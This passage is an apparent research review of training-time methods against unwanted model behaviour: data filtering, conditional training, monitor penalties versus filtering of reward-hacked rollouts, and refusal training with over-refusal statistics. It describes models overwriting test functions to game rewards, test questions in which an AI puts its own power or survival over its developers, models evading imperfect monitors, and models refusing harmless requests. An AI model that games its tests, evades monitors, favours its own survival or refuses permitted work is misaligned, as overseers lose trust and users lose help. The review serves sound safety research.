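The two weighted methods are softer versions of filtering. Reward-weighted regression multiplies a segment's contribution by $e^{R/\beta}$, where $R$ is its reward and $\beta$ is a setting. For toxicity, $R$ runs from 0 for a clean sentence to −1 for a certainly toxic one. The toxic sentence gets 37% of the clean sentence's weight with $\beta=1$ and about 0.005% with $\beta=0.1$. Advantage-weighted regression first subtracts a baseline from the reward, but the result still goes into the exponent, so the weight stays positive and a low score never becomes a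 penalty.

Korbak and colleagues drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them. On toxicity, conditional training reduced the average score from 0.0141 to 0.0011. Filtering came first or second on all three tasks and beat conditional training on code style. Unlikelihood training worked well against toxicity but barely helped on the other two tasks. The weighted methods did little better than standard pretraining and made the models noticeably less capable.

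Filtering also did the most damage to capability of any method on the personal information and code style tasks, as judged by one measure, how far each model's output probabilities were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model. This is probably because filtering discards the good sentences in a bad document along with the bad ones, then repeats the remaining documents to fill the same token budget. The measure is also biased toward models trained in the standard way, as GPT-3 was. When Korbak and colleagues tested the code models on programming problems, filtering was the only method that matched standard pretraining when models had 100 attempts at each problem. Conditional training had the best overall balance between capability and avoiding unwanted behavior, and was slightly better than standard pretraining at predicting the last word of a passage.

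None of the methods made the models safe against a determined user. Korbak and colleagues had another language model write prompts to provoke bad outputs, using the most successful ones as examples for the next round. Conditional training and filtering resisted these prompts best overall, but scores were still getting worse after ten rounds. Conditional training also leaves the bad behavior available and ties it to a label, so a user who can insert the "bad" label should be able to bring it back.

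Korbak and colleagues also tested whether the same feedback works as well when it is introduced later in training. For personal information, conditional training from the start gave a score of 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 when the model received feedback only in the second half of training. They concluded that avoiding a behavior from the start works better than learning it and then trying to unlearn it. But their models were tiny by current standards, and they did not test whether the behavior returned after further fine-tuning.

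### Knowledge the model never acquires

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) later ran that test on larger models in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens, some with and some without documents on biology that could help someone build a weapon. They measured the models' knowledge of this biology with questions on related but fairly harmless facts.

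The filter starts with a list of terms that a language model extracted from 24,453 scientific documents. The stricter version removed any document containing at least two of the terms. It removed 8.42% of the documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage with better data. In the looser version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final stage and kept those it classified as harmless, so only 4.96% of that stage's documents were removed. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed for training.

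The filtered models performed at about chance level when they had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of unrelated abilities, whereas Korbak and colleagues had measured some loss. But the two filters had different targets, and biology papers on a few topics are easier to separate from the rest of the internet than rude sentences or names and addresses.

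O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models what they had missed by fine-tuning them for 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The models remained substantially resistant throughout, and withstood over ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The main safeguard in the comparison was circuit breaking, which trains a finished model to scramble its internal processing of forbidden text. Even fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid it. The same articles had no effect on the filtered models' biology scores, as one would expect if those models had no hidden knowledge to recover.

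A model that resists fine-tuning can still learn what was filtered out if it is trained on enough of the right text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that an attacker who can run 100 steps of fine-tuning can probably run thousands more. They expect obtaining the text to be harder, since the dataset and tests they used cost over $200,000 to make.

The more basic limit is that a model doesn't need to remember information it can read. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to help write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when the relevant abstract was in the prompt. Adding circuit breaking largely prevented this, but no combination of defenses withstood fine-tuning combined with an abstract in the prompt. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore recover much of what the filter removed, though a person with the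 same search tool could find it without the model.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried replacing true documents with false ones. They had a language model rewrite the scientific papers with incorrect facts and added the results to the final stage of pretraining. This was no better than filtering alone, and often raised the models' scores on the biology questions. One possible reason is that the models still learned enough about the subject from the false papers to guess better.

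### Tendencies and documents about AI

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small set of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a harmful request. Tampering with tests seems closer to a general tendency. It takes little more than ordinary programming skill, so a model trained without any accounts of models doing it would still have the skills to tamper.

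A filter aimed at examples of cheating could also miss documents that only describe it. Hu, Wright and colleagues tested the effect of such documents in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking* (Anthropic, 2025). They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write two sets of documents, neither of which contained demonstrations of reward hacking. One set described a fictional world in which Claude often reward hacks, and the other described a world in which it never does. They then trained several pretrained models further on one set or the other.

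In the largest model, the rate of reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after the first set and fell to 3.5% after the second. In a separate model, Claude Haiku, it went from 4.1% to 7.2% after the first set or 2.9% after the second. The results were less consistent in smaller models, where one didn't get worse after the first set and another didn't improve after the second. The test counted some fairly mild behavior as reward hacking, such as using pretentious language in a description of a painting.

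Outright tampering was much rarer. After a little reinforcement learning that rewarded only the format of answers, the Haiku model trained on text about reward hacking tried to overwrite the test function in 0.09% of coding tasks, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. The model trained on that text was the only version that succeeded, in 0.03% of tasks.

More realistic training afterwards reduced tampering to zero or nearly zero, but milder effects sometimes persisted. Hu and colleagues also found a sign that the documents could still matter when their effect was no longer visible. They fine-tuned models to be helpful until almost none of their written reasoning was about getting reward, then trained them in a simple environment that encouraged reward hacking. The models trained on documents about reward hacking then reasoned about reward substantially more than the others. Each set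 of documents was large, at more than 90 million tokens, so ordinary web text about reward hacking might have a much weaker effect.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) examined the effect of ordinary web text, among other things. They trained four versions of a model with 6.9 billion parameters. The first used unfiltered data. For the second, a word-based filter removed 9.30% of the main pretraining documents, covering most discussion of AI along with negative portrayals of other intelligent machines and beings. The other two used unfiltered data plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, about AI systems facing a high-stakes decision. The AI systems chose the bad option in one version's documents and the good option in the other's.

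Each test question described a situation and offered two actions, one of which put the AI's own power or survival over its developers' interests. The synthetic documents covered the situations in questions drawn from articles, but not in those drawn from textbooks. The table shows how often each model picked the bad action before any further training.

| Pretraining data | Article questions | Textbook questions |
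|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering did reduce a tendency here, though the distinction O'Brien and colleagues draw might suggest otherwise. But adding good examples worked far better than removing bad ones, and the effect carried over to situations the added documents hadn't covered. A filtered model has little basis for predicting what an AI would do in such a situation. The added documents provided one, and often described the AI considering the bad option before rejecting it.

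The advantage lasted through supervised fine-tuning and preference training. When a prompt also asked the models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with good examples chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. Timing mattered less than the results of Korbak and colleagues suggest. When Tice and colleagues added the good examples only in the final 1% of pretraining, the fine-tuned model chose the bad action 15.2% of the time, close to the 13.2% they got by including the examples throughout. The added documents reduced average performance on seven standard tests by two to four percentage points.

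Choosing between two written options is very different from acting as a coding agent, and models this small can't do much as agents. Tice and colleagues also had the resources for only one training run per version, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance, though chance is unlikely to explain the gap between 45% and 9%.

### Honest answers that increased cheating

Filtering a model's own outputs is hard because an output contains more than the behavior the filter checks. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, Azarbal, vgillioz and turntrout (2025) fine-tuned a model only on honest solutions and found that it cheated more afterwards.

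GPT-4o-mini received simple programming problems together with their test cases, one of which was wrong. A correct program would fail that test, so the model could pass every test only by writing a special case for the wrong one, which counted as a hack. The prompts used to collect training data included an added instruction to pass the tests even if this required special cases. With this instruction, the model hacked 28% of the time.

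Azarbal and colleagues sampled ten solutions to each problem, kept an honest one where they could, and removed any hacks that remained. A language model judged the solutions, and a manual check caught two or three special cases it had missed. The final set had only 146 examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on these examples, either with the instruction to pass the tests in the prompt or without it. They call the version without the instruction re-contextualization.

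On new problems of the same kind, the version trained with the instruction hacked less than before, as the calculation at the start of this section predicts. The version trained without it hacked significantly more than before, even though it had learned only from honest answers. It hacked nearly as often as a model trained with the instruction on hacks alone. One reader objected that this last comparison is misleading, because training on hacks with the instruction present may just teach a model to hack when told to.

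The likely explanation is that fine-tuning also reinforces the reasoning the model writes before its answer. When Azarbal and colleagues analyzed the honest examples, 50% of the reasoning mentioned the test cases, 32% expressed an intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. In one example, the model had to find the smallest of three numbers, but the faulty test expected 20 for the inputs 10, 20 and 0. The model wrote that it could add a conditional to get around the faulty test, then submitted a correct program. The filter accepted the program, so training also reinforced the idea of the workaround.

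This could increase hacking. Suppose a model normally thinks about passing the tests in 10% of its attempts and hacks in 40% of those, for an overall rate of 4%. Training on honest answers might halve the share of those attempts in which it hacks to 20%, but if the model also starts thinking about the tests in 50% of its attempts, the overall rate rises to 10%. If a model that already thinks about the tests 90% of the time and hacks in half of those cases ended up with the same 50% and 20% after training, its overall rate would fall from 45% to 10%.

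The results for other models fit this pattern. Azarbal and colleagues trained several on the honest examples from GPT-4o-mini, again without the instruction. Hacking increased in GPT-4o but decreased in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which had hacked often before this training. Each model hacked more than the version trained with the instruction left in.

These tests also show that the effect can't be entirely due to subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though nothing in them visibly expresses it. Subliminal learning should work mainly between models with the same starting weights, but the effect also appeared in other models. Subliminal learning may still contribute, since the effect was larger in GPT-4o-mini.

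Several readers found the result less surprising after seeing the reasoning. They argued that if a third of the examples express an intention to pass the tests, the training data are hardly free of the unwanted behavior. Azarbal and colleagues replied that most of the reasoning looks innocent. In a random sample of ten examples, they judged two suspicious, one borderline and seven harmless. Another reader suspected that filtering had left mainly problems that are hard to hack, where the model can talk about a hack but not carry it out. Sampling ten solutions per problem and keeping one makes this less likely, because most problems that the model sometimes hacks would still have an honest solution.

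The most useful suggestions were to train on the programs without the reasoning and to remove examples that mention the tests. Either experiment would show whether the reasoning is responsible. One reader predicted that removing those examples would at least halve the effect in other models. Azarbal and colleagues agreed that such experiments would be valuable, but the published work includes neither.

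"Perfect labels" is therefore accurate only for the final answers. The experiment also depends on an unusual step, since developers don't normally ask a model to cheat and then remove the request from the training data. Azarbal and colleagues say this is almost certainly not why current models reward hack. The narrower practical lesson is that a filter that checks only final answers can let through reasoning that makes the unwanted behavior more likely, and data collected under a bad instruction can retain some of its effect after the instruction is removed.

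### What a filter throws away

A rejected output can also contain things worth learning. In *Unearthing Gems from Stones*, Yang, Ye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 19,000 long solutions that all ended in a wrong answer. The model scored 41.67% on AIME24, a set of competition problems. Qwen's own instruction-tuned version scored 10.00%, and a model trained on correct solutions to the same problems scored 52.75%. Wrong solutions often include correct steps, checks and fresh attempts after an error, and the model evidently learned from these. Much of the gain probably came from learning to reason at length, which both correct and wrong solutions demonstrate.

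Discarding the wrong solutions did more harm in a model that had already learned this style. Yang and colleagues sampled 32 solutions to each of 2,069 problems from a model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Fine-tuning that model on only the correct solutions lowered its AIME24 score by 7.5 percentage points. Every method they tested that also used the wrong solutions did better. Their own method has two other models mark the correct steps in each wrong solution, then penalizes those steps less or even reinforces them. The reverse approach could apply to the honest programs in the perfect-labels experiment, which had fine final answers but some flawed reasoning.

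Filtering toxic text out of pretraining data may also make a model worse at recognizing such text, and so harder to train not to produce it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained models with about a billion parameters on cleaned web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, a forum known for abusive posts. The more 4chan text a model was trained on, the better it identified toxic statements. The table compares models trained with no 4chan text and with 10%, using a toxicity score from 0 to 100 for their responses to one set of prompts.

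| Treatment after pretraining | Clean data only | With 10% from 4chan |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.40 | 49.50 |
| Prompt asking for respectful output | 32.12 | 29.07 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.27 | 37.62 |
| DPO | 38.86 | 27.45 |
| Weak steering | 36.30 | 16.25 |

Steering shifts the model's internal states away from a direction associated with toxicity while it generates text. Without any treatment, the model trained on 4chan text was more toxic, but every treatment left it less toxic than the clean model. Li and colleagues suggest that a rare concept overlaps with others because a model has to fit many concepts into a limited number of dimensions. More examples would then give toxicity a more distinct direction, making it easier to suppress without disturbing anything else. The benefit shrank when 4chan text made up more than about 10% of the data. The 4chan text was added to a fixed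 amount of clean text, so the models trained on it also had more training text overall.

The same pattern may explain an odd result from Tice and colleagues. Adding documents about badly behaved AI made their model slightly worse at first, but after both models received the same fine-tuning, it chose the bad action less often than the unfiltered model.

Rewriting harmful documents can preserve their information without the harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) used a language model to turn harmful web pages into explanations, lessons and conversations. A page offering pictures of a lynching postcard, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains to a child what happened and why it was wrong. They also added examples of refusals and, extending conditional training, marked harmful passages with a special tag so that the model could avoid continuations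 likely to lead to the tag when generating text. Together, these measures cut the success rate of attempts to elicit harmful output from 38.8% to 8.4% in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, though the model also refused somewhat more harmless requests.

O'Brien and colleagues later tested models from this project and found that the filtered versions did not consistently resist harmful fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones. This result differs sharply from those for their own biology models, and it supports their view that filtering is much better at preventing a model from relearning missing facts than at preventing a general tendency from being trained back in.

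## Penalty and filtering compared in the same training runs

Korbak and colleagues compared filtering with a penalty on a fixed dataset. In reinforcement learning, the model can also find new ways to misbehave while either method is in use. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) tested both methods in that setting in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, which expands a benchmark they posted in December 2025.

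In the benchmark, Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, writes programs to solve problems from the practice site LeetCode. The prompt includes the name of the function that will test the program. If the model defines a function with that name, that function replaces the real tests, though the prompt contains no mention of this. A program earns 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for being in the right format. An answer counts as a hack if it passes the model's own tests but fails the real ones.

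Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers. Wong and colleagues trained it with GRPO for 200 steps, with 16 rollouts per problem, and repeated each set-up with three random seeds. Without any intervention, the model learned the hack within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. It then hacked in 79% of its answers to test problems, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests. The test prompts used different names for the testing function than the training prompts did, so the hack was not tied to a single name.

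The penalty subtracted 3 points from every flagged rollout. This lowered the score of a detected hack from 3.5 points to 0.5, the same as an honest failure in the right format, so with a perfect monitor the penalty is equivalent to withholding reward.

Wong and colleagues call filtering "screening". In their 2026 paper, filtered rollouts don't enter the group's average or spread, but they still count toward a separate, small penalty for drifting away from the original model.

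### Why filtering leaked with a perfect monitor

A perfect monitor is possible here because the researchers can run the real tests. With this monitor, hacking stayed at about 0% under the penalty but rose to 0.9% under filtering. The filter removed every full hack, but it kept answers that replaced the tests and didn't count as hacks, either because the program was correct anyway or because it failed even the model's own tests. These attempts became more common during training.

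Suppose a group of 16 rollouts contains four full hacks, and one of its four correct programs also replaces the tests. The advantages are:

| Rollouts | Penalty | Filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, tests left alone (3) | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Correct, tests replaced (1) | +1.73 | +1.41 |
| Full hack (4) | −0.58 | none |
| Honest failure (8) | −0.58 | −0.71 |

Five of these rollouts replace the tests. Under the penalty, their advantages add up to −0.58, so training discourages replacing the tests overall. Under filtering, they add up to +1.41, because only one remains and its program is correct. The model learns from its correct answers to replace the tests, and then also replaces them when its program is wrong.

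Filtering looked less effective in the 2026 experiments, which used ten seeds and 400 steps. Hacking appeared in four of the ten runs that filtered with a perfect monitor. If the true rate is 40%, there is about a 22% chance that none of three runs would show hacking, so the low figure in the first benchmark may partly have been luck. The longer training may also have given hacking more time to emerge.

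In the first benchmark, models trained with either treatment and a perfect monitor unexpectedly became better at coding than a model trained without the loophole. Wong and colleagues suggest that something like attempted hacking may occur even without a loophole, or that hacking may go along with poor reasoning, but they did not test either idea.

### Imperfect monitors

Most developers won't have a perfect monitor, so the first benchmark also included four imperfect ones. Two were simulations that randomly flipped some of the perfect monitor's verdicts, leaving 90% correct in one and 70% in the other. The third was a probe, a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. The fourth was a judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, which read the model's answers.

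With the perfect monitor included, each treatment had 15 runs. Hacking exceeded 20% in four of the filtering runs and one of the penalty runs. This is weak evidence in favor of the penalty, because chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about a third of the time.

Filtering damaged coding ability less than the penalty did. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with filtering solved 2.3 percentage points more of the problems (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 4.3).

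This is probably because every token in a rollout shares the same advantage. When a monitor wrongly flags a correct program, the penalty cuts its score from 3.5 to 0.5, and training makes all of its code less likely. A wrongly flagged program that is incorrect but properly formatted drops to −2.5. Filtering only removes these examples from training. Over many rollouts, a penalty can still target the hack, because the hack appears far more often in flagged rollouts than in others, but each false positive also penalizes some legitimate code.

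False alarms also hurt filtering by shrinking the batch, so undetected hacks make up a larger share of it. In one run with the probe, the filter eventually removed more than half of the rollouts. Ten undetected hacks make up 4% of a batch of 256, but 18% of what remains after the filter removes 200 other rollouts. Their rewards then stand out more because correct answers are rare. Hacking can take over within a few steps, even if the monitor's accuracy stays high.

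The penalty's one failure came with the simulated monitor that was 90% accurate. Nine out of ten hacks scored 0.5 and the tenth scored 3.5, for an average of

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8.$$

This is more than the 0.5 for an honest failure, so hacking still gave a higher average reward whenever the model couldn't solve the problem. Wong and colleagues calculate that a penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. Any penalty above about 3.33 would have made hacking score lower on average than an unflagged honest failure. A larger penalty also subtracts more reward for each false alarm.

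### Why a less accurate monitor did better

The probe was 80% accurate during training, but the penalty runs that used it ended with no hacking. With the 90% accurate simulation, one of the three penalty runs started hacking, and the average hacking rate was 15%.

Wong and colleagues suggest that the probe may have detected precursors of hacking. If so, some of its apparent errors were helpful. A failed attempt to hack doesn't count as a hack, so flagging it lowers the probe's measured accuracy. But the penalty also lowers the attempt's score to −2.5, which discourages hacking before the model succeeds at it. The simulated monitor, by contrast, misses one hack in ten regardless of what the hack looks like, and is as likely to flag an honest program as a failed attempt.

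Accuracy also gives a missed hack and a false alarm equal weight. The judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught roughly 85 to 95% of hacks. The penalty still worked with this judge, while the model learned to hack in two of the three filtering runs. Both the penalty and filtering noticeably reduced what the model learned about coding.

The 2026 experiments support the idea that recall, the share of hacks caught, matters more than accuracy. On a set of test answers, lowering one probe's threshold raised its recall from 51% to 88%, but it also raised the share of honest answers flagged from 10% to 40% and reduced overall accuracy from 76% to 70%. Settings with higher recall still suppressed hacking better in training.

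A judge's accuracy before training also poorly predicted how well its penalty would work. The judges GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B were both about 85% accurate before training, but models trained with a penalty from GLM 5.1 hacked less and solved more problems (19.4%) than those trained with a penalty from Qwen3 235B (12.7%). The more capable judges stayed more accurate as the model's answers changed.

### The cost of a stronger signal

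An intermediate version of the project, *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, added a second environment, medical chat, and presented the results at a workshop. The 2026 paper added a third and varied the size of the penalty in the coding task. A caught hack could lose half the reward for a correct answer, all of it or twice as much:

| Penalty | Score of a caught hack | Score of an honest failure | Effect |
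|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | Hacking still pays |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Withheld reward |
| 6 | −2.5 | 0.5 | Penalty in the strict sense |

Wong and colleagues found that light penalties did not reduce hacking, as expected from the first row. They also compared a fixed penalty for flagged rollouts with one proportional to the monitor's score. Of the three methods, the proportional penalty gives the model the most information, because it also lowers the reward for unflagged rollouts that look slightly suspicious, and filtering gives the least.

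Wong and colleagues put these settings on one scale by dividing the size of the monitor's penalty by the rest of the reward, averaged over the first 20 steps. Models hacked less when this ratio was larger, with a correlation of −0.65. However, models evaded monitors more often when the monitors passed them more information, but this relationship was weaker.

The strongest signal, a proportional penalty with a maximum of 6, also made 40% of runs collapse into useless answers, such as a program that did nothing. Under this scheme, an honest wrong answer with a suspicion score of 0.3 loses 1.8 points, so a trivial answer that raises no suspicion scores higher. Only 12 of the project's 670 training runs collapsed this way. Krishnan and Evans had also seen heavy penalties drive their model to trivial answers.

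Making the problems easier reduced hacking even without a monitor. All ten runs hacked on the usual training set, where the model initially solved 20% of problems, but only 60% did on an easier set, where it initially solved 49%. Easier problems raise the group's average reward, which helps explain the difference. In a group of 16, a first hack has an advantage of 1.73 if three other rollouts are correct, but only 0.88 if eight are. Extending the runs on the easier set to 800 steps barely changed the results, so the easier problems hadn't merely delayed the hacking.

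Wong and colleagues then applied these lessons to the other two environments. In medical chat, a correct answer earns 1 point, but agreeing with a patient's mistaken suggestion earns 0.5. In the biography task, the reward gives double weight to detail, and the model learns to invent facts. The improved monitors flagged more rollouts, the training data were easier, the judges were more capable, and the probes filtered rollouts instead of penalizing them.

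| Environment | Improved probe with filtering | Improved judge with a penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Medical chat | 22.4 points less hacking | 23.2 points less hacking |
| Biographies | 9 points less hacking | 86.2 points less hacking |

These reductions are relative to training without a monitor. In medical chat, both reduced hacking to the level of a model trained without the loophole, with little or no loss of answer quality. Using the probe to filter rather than penalize helped there but slightly hurt in the biography task, where the probe caught only about 30% of the hacks that emerged. So even within one project, whether penalty or filtering worked better depended on the task and the monitor.

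The conference abstract of *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* reports that reward hacking fell from 70–100% to 0%. The November text reports only that some interventions returned it to pre-training levels, and concludes that none fully removed it without affecting performance.

### Building the penalty into the advantage

Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, derive a penalty from the model's internal states, without labeled examples of hacking or a separate judge. They use a similar coding task, with the same 3 points for passing the tests and 0.5 for code that compiles. Their method, Advantage Modification, changes the rewards just before GRPO turns them into advantages.

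Wu and Tang first wrote 80 pairs of sentences, none about coding, that differed mainly in whether the speaker wanted to take an illegitimate shortcut. They then took 60 of the pairs and averaged the difference between the model's internal states for the two kinds of sentence to get a "shortcut" direction. They score each rollout by how far its internal state lies along this direction, then standardize the scores within the group, so $z=1$ is one standard deviation above the group's average.

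Only rollouts with above-average scores lose reward. Wu and Tang tested two formulas, where $\alpha$ sets the strength and $\sigma$ is the logistic function:

$$r'=r-\alpha z \qquad\text{or}\qquad r'=r\,\big(1-\alpha\,\sigma(z)\big).$$

They describe the second formula as a discount, but at their chosen strength of $\alpha=2$ it is a penalty in the strict sense. When $z$ is above zero, $\sigma(z)$ is above one half, so the reward changes sign. A hack worth 3.5 points with $z=1$ ends up at −1.62. The subtraction formula leaves the same hack at 1.5, which is still more than the 0.5 for an honest failure.

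Subtraction also weakens as hacking spreads. If half of the rollouts in a group are hacks and all share the same shortcut score, their $z$ is only 1, because the hacks raise the group's average. This helps explain why the multiplicative formula worked better. The table gives the percentage of test answers that were hacks, followed by the percentage of problems the model solved when it couldn't alter the tests.

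| Model | No treatment | Penalty from a judge | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-mini | 99.9 / 1.2 | 31.6 / 8.1 | 64.8 / 4.2 | 24.9 / 12.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 78.9 / 1.9 | 23.6 / 4.3 | 47.8 / 3.0 | 15.1 / 5.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 79.0 / 11.5 | not tested | 47.9 / 13.2 | 18.1 / 20.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.2 / 14.0 | not tested | 44.0 / 16.2 | 16.0 / 24.5 |

With the multiplicative formula at $\alpha=1$, Phi-4-mini hacked 84.0% of the time, and a hack with $z=1$ would earn 0.94 points, again more than an honest failure. The sharp improvement at $\alpha=2$ therefore fits the rule that hacking has to score worse than failing honestly.

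It is less clear that the shortcut direction itself explains the method's advantage over a judge, because Wu and Tang did not match the two penalties in size. They also write that they read the internal state at the last token of the prompt. All rollouts in a GRPO group share the same prompt, so they would all get the same score and no penalty. The scores presumably came from the rollouts themselves, but the description is unclear. The comparison did not include filtering.

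Wu and Tang's untreated runs give another reason to worry about false alarms. Their models tried to rewrite the tests from the start, but the rewritten tests usually failed too. After about ten steps the models turned to honest solutions, and after about 25 they went back to rewriting the tests, now successfully. To find out why, Wu and Tang limited how many correct rollouts could contribute to each update. The lower the limit, the sooner the models returned to hacking. A filter that wrongly removes honest successes would limit correct rollouts in much the same way, so it could also make models return to hacking sooner.

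### Larger models, other loopholes and later training

All these experiments used models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, which are very small by current standards. Larger models may find hacks that a monitor can't recognize, though their developers may also have better monitors. Results also vary between runs of the same code. One outside user reproduced the hacking in the first benchmark, while another saw almost none.

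The choice of model family also matters. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen models learned to hack them very slowly in reinforcement learning unless a prompt told them to look for hacks. After fine-tuning on some exploits, Qwen models were noticeably more likely to use others only when the prompt asked for hacking, whereas OpenAI's GPT-OSS models generalized to other exploits much more readily. A treatment that stops Qwen from using one exploit may therefore not have been tested against the general tendency to hack that GPT-OSS acquires.

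The researchers also knew the loopholes in advance and could check their monitors against them. In practice, a developer may know about one hack and miss another. *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (2026) reports that, on tasks with both detectable and undetectable hacks, models penalized for the detectable hacks still had a high rate of undetectable hacking. This is a case, observed in training, of the earlier problem of penalizing answer A while missing answer B. Filtering offers no obvious protection against it either.

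None of these studies tested for relapse. Wong and colleagues made a small change of setting by renaming the testing function at evaluation, but neither they nor Wu and Tang removed the monitor and continued training with the loophole open. Doing so would be the closest equivalent to Broomer and Bouton's relearning experiment with rats.

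## Refusal training and other replacement responses

Refusal training teaches the model to replace the unwanted response with a message declining to help, whereas a penalty alone supplies no replacement. Developers use refusal training mainly for harmful requests, such as questions about how to break into a house. Azrin and Holz noted that punishment is also more effective in animals when an alternative response is available.

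### Three ways to teach a refusal

Refusal training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs harmful prompts with refusals and ordinary prompts with helpful answers, then trains the model on both. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the combined loss as

$$\alpha\,L_{\text{refuse}}+(1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{answer}},$$

where the two terms are the ordinary losses on the refusals and on the helpful answers, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. If $\alpha$ is 1, the model trains on nothing but refusals and has no reason to answer anything.

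Preference training can then use a refusal as the chosen response and a harmful answer as the rejected one. The choice of pairs matters because of likelihood displacement. Razin and colleagues found that it made their models refuse less often when most pairs consisted of two refusals.

In reinforcement learning, a grader rewards refusals or penalizes compliance. If every response either refuses or complies, the two schemes give identical GRPO advantages. They differ once the model can do something else, such as write nonsense:

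| Response to a harmful request | Reward for refusing | Penalty for complying |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses | 1 | 0 |
| Writes nonsense | 0 | 0 |
| Complies | 0 | −1 |

The penalty gives nonsense the same score as a refusal, while the reward goes only to refusals. But the model has to refuse occasionally before training can reinforce refusal, which is one reason to start with supervised fine-tuning.

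### Over-refusal

Models with refusal training also turn down some harmless requests, which developers call over-refusal. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", an ordinary question about stopping a computer program. Over-refusal arises because fine-tuning makes a refusal more likely given the whole prompt, and the training examples don't mark which words made a request harmful.

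Xue and colleagues tested this explanation by rewriting harmful training prompts to remove only the harm. A request for help breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents, for example, became a question about opening one legally. They also wrote looser versions, the loosest of which asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office. They then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 that rarely refused anything, using $\alpha=0.2$. Its refusal rate rose from 4% to 71% on the closest rewrites and from 2% to 45% on the loosest. The higher rate on the closest rewrites suggests that shared wording matters. But the 45% rate on prompts with so little in common with the originals suggests that the model had also become more inclined to refuse in general.

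The rewrites also make good training data. In one comparison, Xue and colleagues used about 22,000 ordinary instructions as the harmless part of the training set, and the model then refused 96% of grade-school math problems. When they instead used 248 harmless examples based on the rewrites, the model refused 1%, but it also complied with 8.0% of one set of harmful requests, up from 1.4%. No developer would release a model that refuses 96% of math problems, so the improvement in a well-tuned product would probably be much smaller.

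The refusal's wording may also contribute to false refusals. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) separates the statement that the model won't help from the explanation of why, and attributes a significant share of false refusals to the statement.

Current models mostly no longer refuse the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, the oldest test of over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) credits XSTest with identifying overreaction to particular words as a main cause of false refusals. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models these prompts and several harder sets in August 2026. The table shows the percentage of prompts to which each model wrote a refusal, as judged by two other models. The first three sets contain harmless prompts and the last contains harmful ones.

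| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench-Hard | FalseReject | HarmBench (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4 | 6.2 | 15.7 | 59.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6 | 32.8 | 45.2 | 98.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8 | 9.9 | 26.3 | 71.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8 | 25.9 | 36.7 | 94.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4 | 19.3 | 27.1 | 91.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4 | 7.0 | 15.2 | 82.2 |

Models that refuse more harmful prompts mostly refuse more harmless ones too. The figures for Opus 5 exclude the 17.4% of OR-Bench-Hard prompts and 34.6% of HarmBench prompts that a separate classifier blocked. If blocks count as refusals, Opus 5 goes from the lowest refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard to the third highest. A low refusal rate on HarmBench doesn't necessarily mean that a model gave harmful answers, since a safe partial answer doesn't count as a refusal.

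Refusal rates also depend on how refusals are counted. Jordan found that GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of all the prompts according to the judges, but searching for typical refusal phrases gave a rate of 32.8%, because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. Xue and colleagues relied on similar keywords, so their rates may be inaccurate.

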